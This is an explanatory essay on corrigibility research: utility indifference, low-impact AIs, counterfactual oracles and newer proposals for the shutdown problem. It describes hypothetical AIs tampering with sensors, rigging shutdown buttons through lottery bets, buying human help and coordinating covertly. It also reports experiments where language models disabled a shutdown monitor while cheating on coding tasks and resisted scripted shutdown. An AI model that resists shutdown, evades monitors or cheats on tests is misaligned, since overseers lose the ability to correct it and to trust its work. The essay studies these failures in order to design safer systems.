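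A leak also occurs if the AI can make X more likely. Suppose C is 0, the best action has a utility of 1 if X happens, and the AI could tamper with a sensor, with a 10^-6 chance of faking X. If P(X) is 10^-3, tampering adds only 0.1% to the AI's expected utility, and a small penalty might deter it. If P(X) is 10^-1000, tampering multiplies the AI's expected utility by 10^994.

The designer can remove this incentive by setting C equal to the utility the AI expects if X happens. But *Utility vs Probability* points out that this requires access to the AI's probability estimates, and that C and this expected utility must stay equal whatever happens before X. For example, if X is a coin toss and someone the AI dislikes bets on it, the AI is no longer indifferent to the result.

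### Rival causes

The intended cause of X may also be less likely than some other cause. Suppose there is a 10^-9 chance that an intruder changes the signal in the wire, and that the AI's utility function counts any changed signal as X. The table shows how often the gas would be the cause of a changed signal.

| Probability that the gas changes the signal | Share of changed signals due to the gas |
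|---|---|
| 10^-6 | 99.9% |
| 10^-9 | 50% |
| 10^-15 | one in a million |
| 10^-1000 | one in 10^991 |

At 10^-1000, the AI acts as if an intruder has broken into the building. It might distrust its operators or hide its work. It also has no reason to expect random digits at the end of the wire, because an intruder could send any code. As with argument failure, the overlooked possibility determines the result once the calculated probability is low enough.

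The problem is worse after the ON code arrives. Even if P(X) is 10^-6, the chance that the gas changes the signal into the same code is only 8 × 10^-37. If one intruder in a hundred would send the ON code, the chance that an intruder sends it is 10^-11, which is more than 10^25 times higher. If P(X) is 10^-1000, no code is short enough to help, but at 10^-6 a shorter code would. With 10 digits instead of 100, the gas would produce the ON code with a probability of about 10^-9, and the AI would be about 99% sure that the gas caused the false miracle. Before the code arrived, the AI would act as if the helper had about a 0.1% chance of starting, which may be good enough.

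The developer could instead define X as a change caused only by gas molecules. The utility function would then have to distinguish this cause from all others, with an error rate lower than the probability of the miracle. That might be feasible if the probability is 10^-6, but if it is 10^-1000, any real sensor would be wrong far more often.

People's reactions cause a similar difficulty. Armstrong (2017), in *Corrigibility through stratified indifference and learning*, considers an AI that plans for a world in which operators try to change its goals and the command fails. He notes that this world would be odd, because the operators would try again, try to shut the AI down, or panic that something so improbable had happened. If they knew that the command failed once in a million attempts, they might accept that they had been unlucky. But if they had calculated the probability of failure as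 10^-1000, they would conclude that the calculation was wrong and look for a saboteur, and the AI would plan for that search.

### The lottery and the losing bet

Utility indifference can fail even without leaks or intruders. *Corrigibility* (Nate Soares and colleagues at MIRI, 2015) introduced the term "corrigible" for an AI that lets its operators correct it or shut it down. The paper's version of utility indifference compensates the AI if someone presses the shutdown button, so that the AI expects the same utility whether or not anyone presses it. As a result, the AI acts as if nobody will ever press the button.

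One of the paper's co-authors explained why this is dangerous. The AI could buy a lottery ticket and build a device that presses the button unless the ticket wins. Since the AI acts as if the button is certain not to be pressed, it would also act as if the ticket were certain to win. The same trick would work with odds of one in a million or one in 10^1000, so the AI behaves as if it could make unlikely events happen.

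In a less exotic version, the AI terrifies its operators whenever its plans suffer a setback, so they press the button every time. Because the AI acts as if they never press it, it then behaves as if setbacks can't happen.

The lottery trick fails if an independent random event occasionally blocks the shutdown signal and the AI's compensation equals what it would expect if someone pressed the button but the signal didn't get through. If the ticket loses and the device presses the button, the AI acts as if the signal will fail, but the ticket has still lost. The co-author could not find a way to repeat the trick when the AI can't influence the random event, but had not proved that none exists.

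A commenter in a later discussion illustrated a similar repair with a trip through London. Bob earns £1 for every minute left before midnight when he reaches Tower Bridge. Alice can press a button that changes his destination to St Paul's Cathedral. If he is 20 minutes from the bridge and 30 minutes from the cathedral when she presses it, his reward rises by £10 to offset the longer trip. This amount is calculated from Bob's location at that moment, so pressing the button doesn't make up for time he has already lost in a traffic jam. Bob has no reason to cause or prevent the change, but he also won't spend any time preparing for it, even if Alice is very likely to press the button.

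Armstrong's 2017 post describes a different fix. In his example, people will choose one of two goals for an AI that has a lottery ticket, and the AI can arrange for them to choose the first goal only if the ticket wins. His method, stratified indifference, evaluates each action using the goals people would have chosen if the AI had taken a default action instead. Arranging their choice this way then scores 0.3, compared with 0.325 for leaving them alone. However, the method gives the AI no particular reason to preserve people's ability to choose, because it uses only the goals they would have chosen.

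Even when the event is random and independent, the AI will accept terrible bets. Suppose the signal fails with probability 10^-100. The AI could promise a businessperson that it will have the button pressed, then offer a bet in which the AI pays everything it owns if the signal gets through, and the businessperson pays ten times as much if it fails. The businessperson gladly accepts and almost certainly wins. The AI also wants the bet, because it acts as if the signal were certain to fail.

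Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, treat such bets as part of what the method does, which they call "effective disbelief". If an agent gets the same reward whatever it does when a coin lands heads, it will bet on tails at any odds, just like an agent that believes the coin can never land heads. They require the event to be "unriggable", meaning that no policy the agent could follow changes the event's probability.

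An AI that gives away its money could still be dangerous, because it could use the same method to buy help. It would promise people anything they liked in the worlds it ignores, in return for a small favour in the worlds it cares about. People would have good reason to accept, because the reward would be almost certain. A developer who uses this design should therefore prevent the AI from making bets or contracts that depend on the rare event.

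### An impossibility proof

*An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* considers two reasonable requirements for an agent that should be indifferent to some event, and shows that bad bets are hard to avoid.

- Sane bets: if two actions make the event equally likely, the agent prefers the one with the higher expected utility.
- Weak indifference: if one action is better than another when the event happens and also better when it doesn't, the agent prefers it.

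Suppose Northland and Southland are at war, and an agent should be indifferent to who wins. It can send a courier to either country with a bet on either side. The courier argues for peace so well that the country he visits has only a 10% chance of winning. He charges 0.1 to carry a bet against the country he visits.

| Courier goes to | Bet on | Utility if Northland wins | Utility if Southland wins | Expected utility |
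|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northland | Northland | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Northland | Southland | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Southland | Southland | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Southland | Northland | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.8 |

If the courier goes to Northland, sane bets require the agent to bet on Southland. But placing that bet through Southland avoids the fee and is better whoever wins, so weak indifference requires sending him there instead. Once he is going to Southland, sane bets require a bet on Northland, and weak indifference requires sending him back to Northland to place it. The agent's preferences are therefore circular.

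The proof depends on the courier's ability to change who wins. If no action could change the event's probability, an ordinary agent that maximises expected utility would meet both requirements. Armstrong's condition that the AI can't affect X therefore avoids the circle, but his designs still give up sane bets to make the AI act as if X were certain.

A commenter on the proof questioned whether a safe AI should always make sane bets. Suppose an AI could boost human intelligence either through careful studies or with a virus that also makes people love the AI. If neither plan would lead to a shutdown, an AI that makes sane bets would choose the virus, because it works sooner.

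### Low impact

An improbable event can also provide a standard of comparison. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, want an AI to achieve a modest goal, such as making a few paperclips, without changing the world much. They give it the utility

U = u − μR

where u is the utility from the goal, R measures the AI's impact on the world, and μ sets how much the impact counts. The natural standard for R is a world in which nobody switched the AI on. To give that world a definite probability, they send the AI's ON signal through a noisy gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. R then measures how different the world is likely to be if the signal gets through from how it would be if the gas blocks it.

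One version of R uses millions or billions of unrelated facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole and the closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange. The AI compares the probability of each combination of values with and without the signal, and R is the largest difference. An AI that took over the world would probably disturb many of these facts. As before, R doesn't depend on how likely the gas is to block the signal, as long as the gas could block it.

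Armstrong and Levinstein note that if the signal failed, people would probably question their estimate of its reliability and try to switch the AI on again. The AI's impact could then be measured against a world in which it starts an hour late. A saboteur would be a worse problem. If the gas has a 10^-1000 probability of blocking the signal, then in nearly every world without the signal, somebody cut the wire. The AI could then cause as much disruption as a successful saboteur and still have a low impact by this measure.

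In one of their examples, Armstrong and Levinstein want to avoid a very small probability. The AI recommends one of a thousand shares, and people later announce whether it outperformed the others. The designers compare worlds with and without the AI in which success is announced, so that the AI can give good advice without the success itself counting as impact. A random choice would succeed one time in a thousand. Armstrong and Levinstein write that this probability should not be too low, so that success without the AI is fairly ordinary, as is any world that closely resembles it.

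"Low Impact Artificial Intelligences" also shows how two low-impact AIs could together have a large impact. Suppose people want to aim a laser at an approaching asteroid. One AI, Alice, calculates one coordinate, and another, Bob, calculates the other. Alice considers only worlds in which Bob is off. The laser would miss in those worlds anyway, so she can give the correct coordinate without having much impact. Bob reasons the same way about Alice. Both are in fact on, so the laser hits the asteroid.

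This works only while neither AI can see the other. If they were robots in the same room, each would need a complicated explanation for the other's apparent activity, and nobody could predict what they would do.

Armstrong has also described an agent that gives zero probability to the assassination of President Kennedy. At first it dismisses the films and witnesses as fakes. After years without finding a conspiracy, it might decide that the gunman missed and that the president's head exploded at the same moment from natural causes. Its predictions about the future would then be almost normal. Alice's predictions might also become almost normal if she attributed Bob's activity to an isolated coincidence, but not if she decided that someone was deceiving her.

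### Counterfactual oracles

An oracle is an AI that only answers questions, but its answers can still influence the world. If it is rewarded for accurate predictions, it may choose an answer that comes true because people believe it. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a counterfactual oracle, which predicts what will happen if nobody reads its prediction.

1. The oracle writes an answer.
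2. With some small probability, an erasure event hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system waits for the real outcome and rewards the oracle according to how close the answer was.
3. If there is no erasure, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and people then read the answer.

If F is the quantity in question and o is the oracle's answer, the reward after an erasure could be −(F − o)^2. The oracle then does best by giving the average value it expects F to have after an erasure. It gains nothing by tricking readers, because it gets no reward when anyone reads its answer. This holds only if the oracle can't manipulate the automatic system.

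An oracle that calculated its expected reward perfectly would give the same answer whether the probability of erasure was 10^-6 or 10^-1000. But a neural network that learns from rewards can learn only if erasures happen. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies, using only the erased answers for training. When people could read a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of its original value plus 60% of the prediction. A company that would have made 6 made 7.8 if the oracle predicted 6. As intended, the oracle learned to predict profits without its own influence, so its error fell to zero for erased answers but not for published ones.

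Suppose a larger oracle needs 10,000 erased answers to learn a task.

| Probability of erasure | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1 million |
| 10^-6 | 10 billion |
| 10^-1000 | 10^1004 |

A service with 12 billion requests a week could collect enough erasures in about six days if the probability of erasure were 10^-6, but it would never collect one at 10^-1000. Frequent erasures also become routine, so the staff are less likely to react in ways that affect the outcome.

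The staff must also avoid asking a second oracle the same question after an erasure. If the first oracle predicts that they will, its answer will describe a world in which people read the second oracle's answer. To avoid this, the designers would need a prediction for a world in which both answers are erased. If the two erasures are independent and each has a probability of 10^-6, the probability of both is only 10^-12.

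The erasure could also be hypothetical. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents the oracle with a "twin network", which contains one copy of the world where people read the answer and another where they don't. The reward depends only on the second copy. In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), erasures happen only in the imaginary world that the AI uses for planning. The designer no longer needs a rare physical event, but the answers are only as good as the model of the imaginary world, and without real erasures nobody can check them directly.

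### Recent alternatives

Researchers have kept looking for ways to make an AI accept shutdown. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function can satisfy all five of Soares and colleagues' requirements for corrigibility in every environment of a broad class. It recommends using several, ranked in a strict order of priority, so that the AI considers its task only after satisfying the safety rewards. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats a shutdown command as an emergency stop, whose value doesn't depend on the task. Non-Archimedean utilities allow one kind of value to outweigh any amount of another.

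If an AI ranks safety strictly above usefulness, tiny probabilities can again decide what it does. Suppose one plan's chance of violating a safety rule is lower than another's by 10^-1000. An AI that compares the plans exactly must choose the slightly safer one, even if it is useless. A designer could have the AI treat small enough differences as ties, but would then have to choose a cutoff, which raises the same difficulties as threshold discounting.

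Elliott Thornley has proposed that an AI should compare only histories of the same length, so that it has no preference between a short life and a long one. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) argues that such an AI would treat even a very small chance of surviving a shutdown command as guaranteed. Chances of 10^-6 and 10^-1000 would then affect its plans equally, as in Armstrong's designs.

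Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects to what agents give up under Thornley's approach. Researchers have trained such agents to collect coins in simple games. Suppose a game lasts two moves, or five if the agent presses a button. The agent presses the button about half the time, however many extra coins the longer game offers.

Hudson's own method does without the rare event by rewarding predictions.

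1. Give the AI a free option to refuse any update to its goals, including a shutdown.
2. Predict how well each action would serve the original goal if the AI refused all updates.
3. Reward the AI according to this prediction, even if it accepts updates, and add a small bonus if it does accept them.
4. Give the reward as soon as the AI chooses, and train it to care only about this immediate reward.

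Suppose an AI can go straight to its target or make a detour to disable a shutdown signal. If it refuses updates, the direct route has a payoff of 10 and the detour 8. With a bonus of 1 for accepting updates, taking the direct route and accepting them yields 11, more than any other choice. The designer sets the bonus, so it doesn't shrink with the probability of a rare event. A small flaw in the incentives can still lead the AI to block updates, because the method doesn't discourage ways of blocking them that leave the payoff unchanged. Hudson therefore recommends ensuring that every way of blocking updates lowers the payoff at least slightly.

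Hudson tested the idea on three language models by describing the goal in their instructions. The models had to solve programming tasks that they could pass only by cheating, and were told that a monitor would shut them down if it detected an intention to cheat. When they could disable the monitor, they did so 73.4% of the time with the ordinary goal and 1.0% of the time with Hudson's. They cheated about as often with both goals, so the method did not make them more honest.

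Thorstad doubts that the original problem is as hard as this work assumes. A shutdown request is evidence that continuing would cause harm, so an AI that cares about people would have a reason to comply. He also discusses an experiment in which a script was about to shut down 13 models while they solved maths problems. Three of the most capable models resisted 88% to 95% of the time. When researchers at Google DeepMind told three leading models exactly how to let the shutdown happen, all three complied. Thorstad notes that the first experiment involved no serious harm, so it is weak evidence that an AI would resist shutdown during a catastrophe. For the same reason, the models' compliance is weak evidence that an AI would accept shutdown in that situation.
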